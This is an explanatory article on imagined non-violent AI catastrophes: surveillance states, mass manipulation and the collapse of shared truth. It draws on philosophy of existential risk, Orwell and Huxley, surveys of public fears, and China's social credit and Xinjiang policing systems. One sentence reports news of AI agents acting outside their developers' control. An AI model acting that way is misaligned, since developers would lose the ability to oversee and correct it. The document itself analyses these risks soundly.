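# Surveillance, manipulation and the loss of shared truth as imagined routes to AI catastrophe

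## What a catastrophe without physical destruction would be

Some of the catastrophes that people imagine artificial intelligence (AI) causing don't require anyone to die. In one, a state uses AI to watch everyone and stops any opposition before it can organise. In another, machine-written propaganda works so well that whoever controls it controls what the public thinks. In a third, nobody is in control, but faked recordings and reports become so common that people give up on finding out what is true. The cities still stand in all of these worlds, and the population may even be comfortable. Some philosophers who study the worst risks to humanity nonetheless put certain worlds like these in the same category as extinction, and novelists described such worlds decades before AI became a common worry.

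### Harm that ends and harm that does not

The usual starting point is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. Victims can recover from, or at least cope with, an "endurable" harm, while a "terminal" harm kills them or permanently cripples their prospects. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

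The words after "or" allow a society to count as destroyed while everyone in it is alive. Bostrom gives similar examples for a single person, listing permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence as terminal outcomes alongside death. The prisoner may be in good health, but he has permanently lost the chance to live the sort of life he wanted. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would put all of humanity in that position, including people not yet born.

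Whether a regime counts as an existential catastrophe therefore depends mostly on how long it lasts. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as an endurable risk because humanity could eventually recover from it, though he called it extremely horrible and added that it could be terminal for the groups it persecuted. A much milder regime that lasted for ever could meet the definition even if one that murdered millions did not. The book *Calamity Theory* objects, in its chapter *Endgame Philosophy*, that this puts mass suffering in a lesser category and excludes genocide, which strikes one people and not the species. That is a reasonable complaint about where such a scheme directs attention, though Bostrom did say that endurable does not mean acceptable. The same caution applies to AI, since a surveillance state could be a very great evil without being an existential catastrophe.

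In *The precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020) describes an existential catastrophe as humanity getting locked into a bad set of futures. This could be extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or an unrecoverable dystopia, "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". According to *Dystopia*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Ord calls a dystopia undesired if nobody wants it, enforced if only some do, and desired if most do. The three AI scenarios fit this division fairly well. A surveillance state is an enforced dystopia. Successful manipulation could produce a desired one, because the people under it would have learned to like it. A general breakdown of trust in evidence would be an undesired one.

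Read strictly, Bostrom's wording requires permanence, so a regime that looked unshakeable but fell after two centuries would not have been an existential catastrophe. Ord's test is looser. In passages reprinted in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on choosing a career by its effect on the world, he writes that the regime need not be impossible to escape or last millions of years. What matters is what remains possible once it ends. If all of humanity's chances are still open, the period was a "dark age"; if extinction or collapse has become much likelier than recovery, it was an existential catastrophe. The test is sensible, but people living under the regime would have a hard time applying it. They also couldn't learn from the error, because, as Ord told Andy Fitch in an interview about the book, an existential catastrophe leaves no next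 time in which to do better.

People disagree about whether a dictatorship could last that long. The economist Bryan Caplan, whose argument 80,000 Hours summarises, looked at how totalitarian regimes have ended so far. Foreign armies defeated some of them. Others softened after a dictator died, as the Soviet Union did under Khrushchev, partly because news arrived that people in freer countries lived better. A totalitarian world government would have no foreign enemies and no freer neighbours. Better surveillance would help it against revolt at home, and technology that lengthened the leader's life would postpone the problem of succession. A dictatorship so stable that nobody inside or outside can remove it is called authoritarian lock-in. Caplan put the chance of perpetual totalitarianism within the next thousand years at 5%. 80,000 Hours thinks it is much lower, because most long-lasting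 tyrannies would still end some day. Both estimates are judgements that don't rest on any record of past cases. Ord expects AI to automate detailed monitoring of public places and online life, but he also counts the internet and encrypted messages as new tools for rebels.

### Orwell and Huxley

When people talk about this kind of catastrophe, they tend to draw on two English novels. One is Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), in which a single party rules through fear. The main character, Winston Smith, has a telescreen in his flat, a device that broadcasts while it listens and watches whatever is in front of it. It cannot be turned off. Winston never knows when the Thought Police are watching him, so he behaves as if they always are, and the police don't need to watch everyone all the time.

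The other half of the system is Winston's job at the Ministry of Truth, where he rewrites old issues of *The Times* to match the Party's current version of history. The originals go down a chute called the memory hole. Surveillance and falsification support each other. When Winston starts a diary, he isn't sure what year it is, because nobody can pin down a date to within a year or two, and he expects death or a labour camp if the police find the book. Surveillance keeps people from making private records that would contradict the official one. The falsified record leaves anyone inclined to resist with nothing to compare the present against, much as Caplan's world government would leave them no other country to look at. According to the Wikipedia article *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the adjective "Orwellian" covers both secret surveillance and the manipulation of recorded history.

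Aldous Huxley thought *Nineteen Eighty-Four* profoundly important but its forecast wrong. In an October 1949 letter to Orwell, reproduced in Open Culture's *Aldous Huxley to George Orwell* (2018), he doubted that rule by brute force could go on indefinitely, because it was wasteful. He expected rulers to discover within a generation that conditioning infants and hypnotising people with the help of drugs worked more efficiently than clubs and prisons, and that "suggesting people into loving their servitude" would satisfy their lust for power just as fully. The rulers in his own *Brave New World* need little force because they keep people docile with a drug called soma and an endless supply of casual sex.

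That makes Huxley's world harder to call a catastrophe and harder to leave. Someone who believes that only pleasure matters might see little wrong with it, and according to the EA Forum entry, which worlds count as dystopias depends on one's moral theory. Bostrom, by contrast, cited *Brave New World* as a well-known example of a world order that uses surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt and then closes off humanity's future. A recent AI version appears in an 80,000 Hours interview with Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought. In that scenario, Americans go along with the system because they are getting rich, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else hears.

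### The scenarios as chains of steps

In security, a threat model is a step-by-step account of how a harm would happen. People who tell pollsters they worry about AI surveillance seldom give one. The three chains of events below are reconstructed from survey wording and public debate, and no survey has shown that people believe in them in this form.

Much of the wording comes from Travis M. in *What concerns people about AI?*, a report on an October 2025 survey of Americans. The three leading worries were misinformation, scams and manipulation, and authoritarian control. Participants rated sixteen worries that the researchers had listed. Pollsters call such ratings prompted answers, as opposed to unprompted answers, which people give in their own words.

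**Surveillance.** Mass surveillance means collecting and analysing information on a whole population, not on named suspects.

1. The state collects data on everyone, from street cameras to private messages.
2. Machines read the data and pick out people who dissent.
3. The state punishes those people.
4. Others take the lesson, and no opposition can form.

AI matters most at step 2. Travis M. and colleagues explain why in the longer description they showed to about half of the participants. Authoritarian governments used to depend on crude keyword searches or on officials reading people's letters, and the amount of work limited them. Punishment needs no new technology, but it does need a government that is willing to punish and courts that do not stop it, so the same cameras could have very different effects in two countries.

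**Manipulation.** Here the harm runs through people's beliefs and wishes, as in Huxley.

1. Someone uses AI to produce persuasive messages in great numbers, perhaps fitted to each reader.
2. The messages reach people.
3. They change minds.
4. Whoever sends them can steer the public.

The survey's examples of manipulation are mostly smaller than this. A scammer clones a child's voice and rings the parents for money, or a company tailors marketing emails to what it knows of each customer. The description of misinformation includes a political example, a hypothetical network of millions of fake accounts that behave like ordinary users until, on command, they all start pushing the same propaganda. Steering an electorate is much harder than cheating one frightened parent, who acts within the hour on a single lie, because voters hear from rival campaigns and from each other and have months to reconsider.

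**Information collapse** is the imagined state in which people can no longer agree on, or find out, what is true. It would come about through deepfakes, which are audio, images or video that someone has made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen.

1. Fakes spread.
2. People cannot tell them from genuine material.
3. They come to distrust genuine evidence as well.
4. Institutions that depend on agreed facts, such as courts and elections, stop working.

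The survey's short definition covers the two ends of this chain, the rapid spread of false content and the damage to "public trust and democratic processes". The steps in between come from public debate. Step 3 is the least obvious and may matter most. It produces what researchers call the liar's dividend, the benefit a guilty person gets from calling real evidence fake because convincing fakes exist. The audience only needs to have heard of deepfakes, so step 3 could happen even if most people were quite good at spotting them. The scenario also differs from Orwell's, because the Ministry of Truth imposes one false record, while an information collapse produces countless versions that nobody controls.

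Each chain breaks if any of its steps fails. If, as an illustration, every step had an 80% chance of happening once the one before it had happened, all four would happen about 41% of the time. Long stories with plausible parts tend to seem more likely than they are, so it helps to look at the steps separately. It is also possible to underestimate the danger, because a chain that stops at step 3 can still do great damage. A state that jails its critics, for example, does them grave harm even if an opposition survives.

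None of the three chains includes a step that makes the result permanent. For surveillance and manipulation, one of Caplan's conditions, such as a world without free countries, could supply that step. Information collapse is harder to make permanent because no ruler maintains it. It would last only if a society that couldn't agree on facts also couldn't agree on how to fix the problem, or if somebody used the confusion to take power.

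### Power concentration and epistemic risk

Experts tend to discuss these dangers under two broader headings. One is power concentration, in which a small group gains lasting control that others cannot check. Some studies call this "power centralization". 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes an extreme case in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. An AI-enabled coup is one way this could happen. Bostrom had already described a similar outcome in 2002, in which a small group controls the first superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) and builds a world government around the group's own values.

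Epistemic risk is the risk that a society loses its ability to form true beliefs and settle disputes about facts. It is broader than information collapse, since a society could lose that ability slowly and without a flood of fakes. Work to protect against this risk is called epistemic security.

The two dangers can reinforce each other. 80,000 Hours argues that it is easier to take power from people who cannot understand what is happening or cannot coordinate, and that those who have taken power can more easily control what everyone else learns. Some expert ratings of these dangers come from a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which participants see each other's anonymous answers and may revise their own.

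Each of the real cases below provides evidence about particular steps in the chains. China's social credit system and the policing platform in Xinjiang bear on data collection, machine reading and punishment. The 2026 dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon concerns who decides whether machines may read a population's data. Persuasion experiments measure whether messages change minds, mostly among people who have agreed to read them, so they provide less evidence about whether propaganda reaches people in ordinary life. Election deepfakes show how far fakes have spread and what effects they had. Laboratory studies of trust examine whether doubt about fakes makes people doubt genuine evidence too.

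## What surveys find about fears of surveillance, manipulation and misinformation

Americans were worried about AI surveillance and manipulation nearly four years before ChatGPT was released. For a report published by GovAI (2019), a research centre on AI policy, the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked people how important they thought various problems of governing AI were. Respondents considered many of them important, and gave priority to protecting data privacy and preventing AI-enhanced cyber attacks, surveillance and digital manipulation. Younger people and people with degrees in computer science or engineering were less concerned.

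Pollsters have asked about these fears many times since, with widely varying results. In late 2025, 52% of Americans in one very large survey were worried about misinformation. About three months later, the figure in another survey was 84%. Opinion is unlikely to have moved that fast, so most of the difference probably comes from how the pollsters asked.

### Answers chosen from a list

Much of the wording for the three scenarios comes from a small October 2025 survey by Travis M. and colleagues at Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes studies and tools on reasoning. They recruited 403 Americans online and asked them to rate sixteen concerns, shown one at a time in random order, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Every concern except the possible suffering of AI systems averaged above 2 ("somewhat concerned"). With so few participants, the order of neighbouring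 items is mostly uncertain. The top three were misinformation, scams and manipulation, and authoritarian control, and only the fourth item, job losses, had a confidence interval that overlapped with any of theirs.

Concentration of power was a separate item and came fifth. The researchers defined it as the risk that a few individuals, corporations or governments gain disproportionate control over society by monopolising advanced AI. A government that controls its people through AI is surely an example of concentrated power, so the most likely explanation for the difference in ranking is how the two risks were defined. The definition of authoritarian control listed things that happen to ordinary people, "pervasive surveillance, manipulation, and suppression of freedoms on a massive scale", while the definition of concentrated power described who would gain control. The longer descriptions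 do not explain the difference, since they raised average concern by only 0.14 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

The definitions also make it hard to say which scenario people had in mind. Someone afraid of street cameras and someone afraid of state propaganda would both have rated authoritarian control highly. The manipulation item covered only tricks played on individuals, and political propaganda came under misinformation. These ratings therefore don't show how many Americans fear propaganda that the public can't resist.

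A high rating for any one fear, such as surveillance, partly reflects general unease about AI. People who were very worried about one item tended to be worried about all of them, with an average correlation of 0.48 between items, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. Political leaning and self-reported knowledge of AI didn't predict this unease, and all the demographic traits together explained only 8% of the variation. More people expressed high concern about what AI would do to society (55%) than about what it would do to their own lives (35%).

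Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the chatbot Claude, commissioned a far larger survey, the Anthropic Public Record. YouGov polled 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025, and weighted the answers to match the population. Respondents marked which of twenty possible harms concerned them personally, then rated how worried they were on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted everyone above the lowest point as worried. By that generous definition, 64% worried about job loss, 56% about cognitive dependency (people becoming unable to think for themselves) and 52% about misinformation.

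Anthropic names surveillance among the most common fears, alongside criminal use of AI, but adds that a majority was "not worried" about each harm except job loss, cognitive dependency and misinformation. By this measure, fewer than half of Americans worried about surveillance. The least common fear was a rogue AI destroying civilisation, at 27%, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*.

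As an AI company, Anthropic has an interest in what the public thinks about AI, and particularly about surveillance, which was at issue in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon. It also ended its account of the results with its own policy proposals. YouGov's fieldwork and the survey's size, which gives a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points, protect against a distorted sample but not against a slanted list of harms or a convenient cut-off. Still, an AI company would be unlikely to invent some of the results. Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, and 71% wanted the government involved in regulating it.

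The highest percentages come from a survey that YouGov ran on its own account between 18 February and 1 March 2026, with 2,177 adult US citizens. When asked about the effects of technology, 84% were very or somewhat concerned about misinformation, 83% about personal privacy and 76% about government surveillance, while 41% were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race. People often quote such numbers as if they were about AI, but these questions covered technology in general. A respondent could have been thinking of Facebook, or of a phone that records where its owner goes. In the same survey, 53% said that social media had been bad for society and 43% said the same of AI.

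The difference in question format works in the same direction. YouGov asked people to rate each effect, so anyone with a mild misgiving could say "somewhat concerned". Anthropic's respondents first had to pick a harm from a list as one that concerned them personally, and people with mild misgivings might well have passed over it. The rankings are more informative than either percentage, because both percentages depend partly on how the question was asked. Misinformation is at or near the top in all three surveys.

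The YouGov survey found that half of Republicans at least somewhat trusted the US government to use technology responsibly, compared with 29% of Democrats. For law enforcement agencies, the figures were 71% and 45%. Donald Trump, a Republican, was president at the time, so some of the fear of state surveillance may depend on who is in power. That would affect how much resistance a surveillance state would meet. The survey did not break down its surveillance question in a way that would settle this, and many Republicans may have trusted the police while disliking surveillance in principle.

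### Answers in people's own words

Surveys that list harms can only show how people react to the harms researchers thought of. To find out what people would raise on their own, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, recruited 330 Americans whose age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning matched the population. Each participant wrote down a fear and a hope about AI, in 70 to 350 characters, before seeing what well-known people in AI had said. The researchers then grouped similar statements with the help of software and counted how often each theme occurred.

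Loss of jobs came up 144 times, followed by irresponsible use of AI (66), misinformation (55) and AI becoming uncontrollable (49). Loss of personal privacy came up 17 times, as often as increased global conflict and less often than AI gaining consciousness (19).

The figure of 17 understates worry about surveillance, because the researchers put unauthorised surveillance under irresponsible use, together with crime, exploitation by corporations and governments, energy consumption and copyright. But even if all 66 answers in that category had been about surveillance, which they weren't, the total would be 83, still far short of 144. The misinformation answers mostly concerned deepfakes. One participant mentioned videos of public figures saying things they never said, and another mentioned the cloned voices of loved ones. The fake videos are a step towards information collapse, but voice cloning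 is a way of stealing money and could become very common without leaving anyone confused about public facts.

The same researchers went through interviews with the hundred people whom *Time* magazine had named as the most influential in AI, where privacy came up 12 times and jobs 13 times. The comparison is rough, because the interviewees included people who study surveillance or campaign against it, and journalists chose the questions. Still, it fits the idea that people who work on AI think of surveillance more readily than others do.

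In April 2026, YouGov had an AI interviewer ask members of its panel what they would say to the leaders of the biggest AI companies. The AI asked up to twelve questions, including follow-ups based on the answers. The most common theme in the 1,184 interviews was the usefulness of AI in everyday life, at 63%, followed by the accuracy and trustworthiness of information. Work and the economy came up in 29% of interviews; privacy, data and surveillance in 21%; and long-term existential risk in 20%. YouGov warns that the participants, who had volunteered to chat with an AI, don't represent the country.

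Again, the themes are broader than the scenarios. The information theme covered deepfakes, but also chatbots' mistakes, their biases and whether companies label what they produce, and YouGov's analysts connected it with the tedium of checking a chatbot's answers. The man they quote on privacy wanted to opt out of having his data used for training and to be able to delete it easily. His is a customer's complaint, which differs from the fear of a government reading everyone's messages to find dissenters, but both would count towards the 21%.

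Nearly all of this evidence is American, but two larger projects covered more countries. In one, Anthropic invited users of Claude in December 2025 to talk to an AI interviewer about their hopes and fears. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that people in 159 countries answered, in 70 languages. The Indian Express' *Anthropic study reveals what users expect from AI and what worries them* lists the main fears as unreliability (26.7%), jobs and the economy (22.3%) and autonomy and control (21.9%). Misinformation and surveillance ranked lower. People who use a chatbot every day have good reason to put its mistakes first, so the order would probably be different among people who never use one.

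The research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 members of the public in fifteen countries. GZERO Media (2026) reports that the most common fears were losing jobs, losing control of advanced AI and misuse by bad actors, and that many respondents described AI that "takes control". This differs from a surveillance state or a propaganda regime, where people are in charge and use the machines. North Americans were the most pessimistic about what AI would do to society, and Nigerians the most optimistic, followed by Vietnamese, Indians and Brazilians, so an American ranking of fears shouldn't be taken to represent the world's.

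### What the gap means

Two YouGov studies, less than two months apart, show the effect of prompting most clearly. When the pollsters named the topic, 76% of people said that government surveillance concerned them. When people could talk about whatever they liked, 21% brought up privacy, data or surveillance. Some of that drop has other causes. The interviewees were volunteers, the earlier survey was about all technology, and an imaginary meeting with company bosses is an odd place to complain about governments. But the figure for the end of humanity also fell, from 41% to 20%, even though that topic would suit such a meeting.

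When a survey lists harms, people can object to all of them, including ones they hadn't been thinking about. People who answer in a sentence or two of their own have to choose, and they tend to choose what could affect them personally. Losing a job is easier to imagine and name than mass surveillance, particularly for people who don't believe that anyone is watching them.

People may therefore care about an issue that few of them mention unprompted. Hardly anyone asked to name their fears would mention the purity of tap water, but most would be furious to learn that theirs was contaminated. Prompted answers are a better guide to how people might react once an issue is in the news, while unprompted answers are a better guide to what they are likely to raise with a politician, or vote on, before then.

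British surveys have asked nearly the same question about extinction with and without a list of answers. In Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), respondents named the three things most likely to wipe out humanity in the next hundred years, with no list to choose from. Climate change came up most (58%), then nuclear weapons (42%) and pandemics (37%), and an estimated 9% of adults named AI. YouGov had been asking Britons to pick up to three causes from a list. In 2016 only 5% picked robots or AI, but YouGov (2023) found a sudden rise of ten points after the arrival of ChatGPT and a public warning about extinction signed by senior figures in the field. That puts the prompted figure at roughly 15% or more, above the 9% who named AI unprompted a year later. The main threats ranked in much the same order with both methods, so in this case the list raised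 the figure for AI without changing the general picture.

Giving people a list of fears to rate changes the results more for surveillance than for misinformation. People rate misinformation at or near the top when they see it on a list, and it is among the first few things they mention when they don't. Surveillance also rates high on lists, especially next to words like "regimes" and "suppression", but mentions of it are scattered or absent when people write their own answers.

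The open answers rarely, if ever, mention manipulation on the scale that Huxley imagined. None of the twelve themes that Moreira and colleagues counted is about AI changing what people want or believe, except through false information, though a few such answers may have been counted under irresponsible use. People do report manipulation when asked about it directly. In a May 2026 poll described in *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), 22% of Americans who use chatbots said that they had felt manipulated. That answer concerns the user's own dealings with a chatbot, so a person might say yes because it flattered them or kept them talking, even if no propagandist was involved.

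People may also report manipulation inaccurately, since someone fully persuaded by propaganda would not feel manipulated. The 22% could therefore overestimate or underestimate how often chatbots influence their users. Experiments are a better way to find out.

### Extinction and present harms

The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, found that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". YouGov's figure seven months earlier was 41%, but YouGov asked whether a technology *will* cause the end of the human race, which is a much stronger claim. Quinnipiac's interviews also followed widely reported warnings about AI agents acting outside their developers' control. No one can tell how much of the 32-point difference is due to the wording and how much to the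 news.

In the same poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing harm. This fits Anthropic's finding that Americans worry more about misuse than about AI going rogue. It also fits the surveillance and manipulation scenarios, in which someone uses AI against everyone else, but it is weak evidence that people fear those scenarios in particular, because respondents who chose human misuse might have been thinking of biological weapons, drones or fraud.

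Some researchers and campaigners have feared that talk about extinction would draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing, including disinformation. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* summarises three online experiments in which the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about present threats, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI. The researchers then compared how worried the groups were.

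The headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of it, but no less concerned about biased decisions, lost jobs and other present problems, which remained the greater worry. Hoes and Gilardi published these results in April 2025. They are good evidence against the simple version of the complaint, in which people have a fixed amount of worry and one fear pushes out another. The Clearer Thinking survey also supports this, since people who feared one thing tended to fear the rest.

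The experiments can't rule out that extinction crowds out present harms in the press or in legislatures, even if it doesn't in people's minds. Newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time, so either could neglect deepfakes in favour of extinction while the public went on worrying about both. Reading a few headlines in one sitting is also a weak substitute for years of coverage. The division between present and future threats fits surveillance, manipulation and the loss of shared truth badly, because these are present problems that people expect to grow. The experiments counted misinformation as a present threat, but a complete collapse of shared truth would presumably have belonged with the catastrophes.

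### Worry and belief

The main limitation of nearly all these surveys is that they measure worry about a harm, and someone can be extremely worried about one without believing that it leads to catastrophe. A woman whose father lost his savings to a cloned voice has good reason to choose "extremely concerned" for AI scams, even if she doesn't expect society to fall apart. In the scenarios' terms, the surveys measure how people feel about step 1 or step 2, but not whether they expect steps 3 and 4.

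A few surveys have asked what people believe, mostly about extinction. In the 2023 AI, Morality, and Sentience survey, reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), 47.9% of American respondents agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction", and 57.2% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems. At least 5% must therefore have agreed with both. The two beliefs are compatible if one expects people to use a controllable AI to destroy each other, but probably few respondents had reasoned this way. People tend to agree with survey statements, especially on subjects they have never thought about.

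A Yahoo/YouGov poll of 1,770 adults in October 2025 has the same problem. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* reports that most respondents thought it likely that AI would one day destroy humanity, while 61% thought it likely that AI "will never surpass human intelligence". Answers like these suggest that many people have a vague sense that AI could end badly but no definite idea of how.

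Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) came closest to asking about the scenarios themselves in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*. They asked American registered voters and AI experts to rate the likelihood and impact of eighteen risks, which ranged from misinformation and systemic bias to the collapse of civilisation. This improves on asking about concern, because it separates how probable people think a harm is from how bad they think it would be. Voters rated the risks as more likely and more damaging than experts did. But misinformation and collapse were separate items, so the ratings don't show whether a voter who rated both highly expected misinformation to cause the collapse or expected another cause, such as a pandemic.

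Rainie and Anderson come closer to measuring the slow loss of judgement. In their poll, 55% of American adults were not confident that people will keep their ability to think critically and evaluate information as AI spreads, and only 15% were confident. This is a fear about the future and about other people, and it is very close to epistemic risk. In Anthropic's survey, 56% worried about cognitive dependency, but only about a fifth of them said that losing access to AI tomorrow would significantly disrupt their lives, compared with about a third of those who weren't worried. Most people who feared dependence therefore didn't report being dependent themselves. The fear may be exaggerated, or dependence may be hard to notice in oneself, and the survey can't distinguish between the two.

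None of these surveys included a question about whether people expect AI to bring about a regime that nobody can remove, or a society that can no longer settle what is true. A pollster could break the surveillance scenario into steps, asking how likely the government is to monitor everyone's messages, how likely it would then be to punish critics, and whether people could still vote it out. The answers would show which steps the public doubts. Surveys of experts have begun to include such outcomes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 specialists each chose their three greatest concerns about AI for the next five years, and 23.5% included power centralization, 22.1% disinformation and influence, and 21.6% a "loss of consensus reality".

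## China's social credit system and the policing platform in Xinjiang

China's social credit system is the example people most often give to show that the surveillance scenario has already come true. China has no single score that decides who may board a plane or get a job, although in the version familiar in the West, an algorithm calculates one from everything that cameras and software see citizens do. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a less famous policing system in the north-western region of Xinjiang, comes much closer to the scenario. It picked out people whom officials then questioned and sometimes locked up, though it seems to have contained less AI than the authorities advertised.

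### The score that does not exist

The idea that China gives every citizen a score spread quickly in 2018. Ed Jefferson (2018), in *No, China isn't Black Mirror*, collected headlines announcing that the television series *Black Mirror* was coming true in China. The reporters meant the episode "Nosedive", in which everyone has a personal rating. That October the US vice-president, Mike Pence, called social credit "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life". The China specialist Jamie Horsley replied in *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real* that the system as people generally describe it doesn't exist. People have kept repeating the idea despite such corrections. Vincent Brussee's *China's social credit score* gives examples from European parliamentary debates and online commentary, including a claim that anyone whose score drops to 950 will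 have to undergo re-education.

CHRGJ (2021), a human rights centre at New York University, noted that people often mistake Alibaba's Sesame Credit and Tencent's WeChat score, which are voluntary commercial schemes, for the government's programme. Foreign coverage of a planning document for 2014 to 2020 added to the confusion by giving the impression that one integrated system would start at the end of that period.

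The picture also had some basis in fact. From the early 2010s, some Chinese cities tried out point systems. According to Brussee, Suining reportedly took points from people for petitioning the government or for online comments, Rongcheng did so for littering and jaywalking, and Suzhou planned penalties for cheating in online games. In late 2016 the State Council, China's cabinet, talked of exploring a scoring system for "personal integrity". But Chinese official media criticised many of the pilots for illegally restricting people's rights or tracking behaviour unrelated to credit, and by 2019 the central authorities had told cities not to use scores to penalise citizens. Rongcheng made its scheme voluntary in 2021 and now only gives rewards. Brussee compares the surviving schemes to airline loyalty programmes and says few people use them.

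The legal scholar Jeremy Daum, in *Untrustworthy*, divides China's actual social credit system into financial credit reporting like that in many countries, campaigns to teach honesty, and the enforcement of laws through blacklists. The penalties come mainly from the blacklists. When a regulator lists a company for a serious violation, such as selling tainted food, other agencies add penalties of their own, and the company may then struggle to get a licence to trade securities. The notorious ban on buying plane tickets comes almost entirely from a separate list that the courts keep of people who refuse to carry out a valid judgment.

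In *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a study for the German research institute MERICS, Drinhausen and Brussee (2021) counted how often the system's national and provincial documents mention different groups. Companies accounted for 73.3% of the mentions, government bodies for 13.3% and individuals for 10.3%. They estimate that the authorities blacklist between 0.15% and 0.3% of citizens a year, or two to four million people in a population of about 1.4 billion.

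They also found the social credit system the least digitised of China's technology-driven monitoring schemes, because it depends heavily on human investigations, reports and decisions. Daum and another specialist, Kendra Schaefer, described it in Asia Society's *The Confusion is a Feature, not a Bug!* as a pool of records that government agencies already had. According to The Spectator, which interviewed Brussee and Daum, it doesn't use the data that shopping and social media companies hold on their users.

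Social credit is mainly a way of punishing people rather than monitoring them, and it runs on ordinary paperwork. It can still be abusive without AI. The blacklists help to enforce every law, including the censorship rules. Officials in Inner Mongolia threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of schools with a compulsory Mandarin curriculum, and some state schools refused pupils whose parents were on the debtors' list.

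Most of the changes since then have concerned business. In March 2025 the Communist Party and the government issued a guideline with 23 measures, which China's State Council presented as a step towards a unified national market. More than ten years after the first national plan, an official commentary still listed fragmented rules and "data silos" among the problems to fix. New rules on "credit repair", which lets companies get negative records removed, took effect on 1 April 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China*. That same month, Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026) reported plans for common rules on rating companies' credit, partly to help small firms borrow. The 2025 guideline covers "all types of entities", so it leaves room for a wider system later. Xinhua's *China's top legislature supports reform, development through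 quality legislation* (2026) summarises the legislature's plans without mentioning the comprehensive Social Credit Law, which officials first drafted in 2020, though a summary could easily leave it out.

Brussee asks why Beijing would build a score for the whole population, most of whom cause it no trouble, when it already has covert tools for suppressing particular groups. Daum worries that the fictional score distracts people from what Beijing has done with those tools in Xinjiang.

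### How the Xinjiang platform worked

The most detailed account is Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The organisation obtained a copy of the phone app that connected police and other officials to the platform, and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it. The researchers could then recreate many of the app's screens and read its source code. They didn't log in or connect to its servers, so they learned much more about what officers had to do than about how the central system worked. The version they examined dates from November 2017, and the platform may have changed a good deal since.

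The authorities were then running an anti-terrorism campaign that Human Rights Watch regards as mass repression of the region's 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. By credible estimates, up to one million people were in "political education" camps.

The platform used each person's national identity number to link records that are normally kept separately. Cameras, some with facial recognition, supplied images. Checkpoints recorded who passed, and some also collected identifying codes from people's phones without their knowledge. Other data covered electricity use, petrol purchases, parcels and the movements of phones and cars. Officials added details from home visits, including a person's height in centimetres, blood type and the colour of their car.

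Many of the triggers for an investigation were ordinary events:

- A phone, identity card or car dropped out of the system's sight.
- Someone used a phone or car in another person's name.
- A household used an "unusual" amount of electricity.
- Someone left their registered area without permission, or stayed abroad "too long".
- A relative got a new phone number.

The app also listed 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp and many VPNs (programs that hide what a user does online), and 36 types of people for special attention. Much of this seems to have run on simple rules. For example, one rule was to investigate when the driver buying petrol was not the car's registered owner. Human Rights Watch couldn't tell whether the central system used anything more advanced.

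Once the platform had flagged someone, it sent an officer an "investigative mission". In a case about electricity use, the officer visited the household, chose from a menu of explanations such as new appliances, renovation or "no explanation", and then decided whether the police should investigate further. At checkpoints, the app could instruct officers to collect information from a person, hold them for interrogation or arrest them immediately.

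Elsewhere, authorities used the platform's data to generate lists of people to consider for detention. Official documents stated that those "who ought to be taken, should be taken". A woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Inzhu said police found WhatsApp on her husband's phone. He told them it had come with the phone, which he had bought abroad, and she sent a receipt to prove it. The authorities took him to a camp shortly afterwards. A single interview can't establish why, but the platform's app did instruct officers to look for that kind of software.

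The Chinese government says it needs these measures to fight separatism, terrorism and extremism. Xinjiang has suffered violence, including the 2014 bombing of a market in its capital, Urumqi, and in March 2019 the government claimed to have arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists there since 2014. Officials have said that their systems target terrorists "with precision". Some of the instructions in the platform's app fit that purpose, such as checking phones for violent videos. But Human Rights Watch found that many, if not most, of the behaviours the app singled out had no clear link to terrorism, and that Chinese law defines extremism broadly enough to cover an "abnormal" beard.

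### Rare targets and false alarms

The claim of precision would be doubtful even if the platform had been far more accurate than simple rules are likely to be. Suppose a population of 1,000,000 contains 100 real targets, and a test flags 99% of the targets and clears 99% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
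| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

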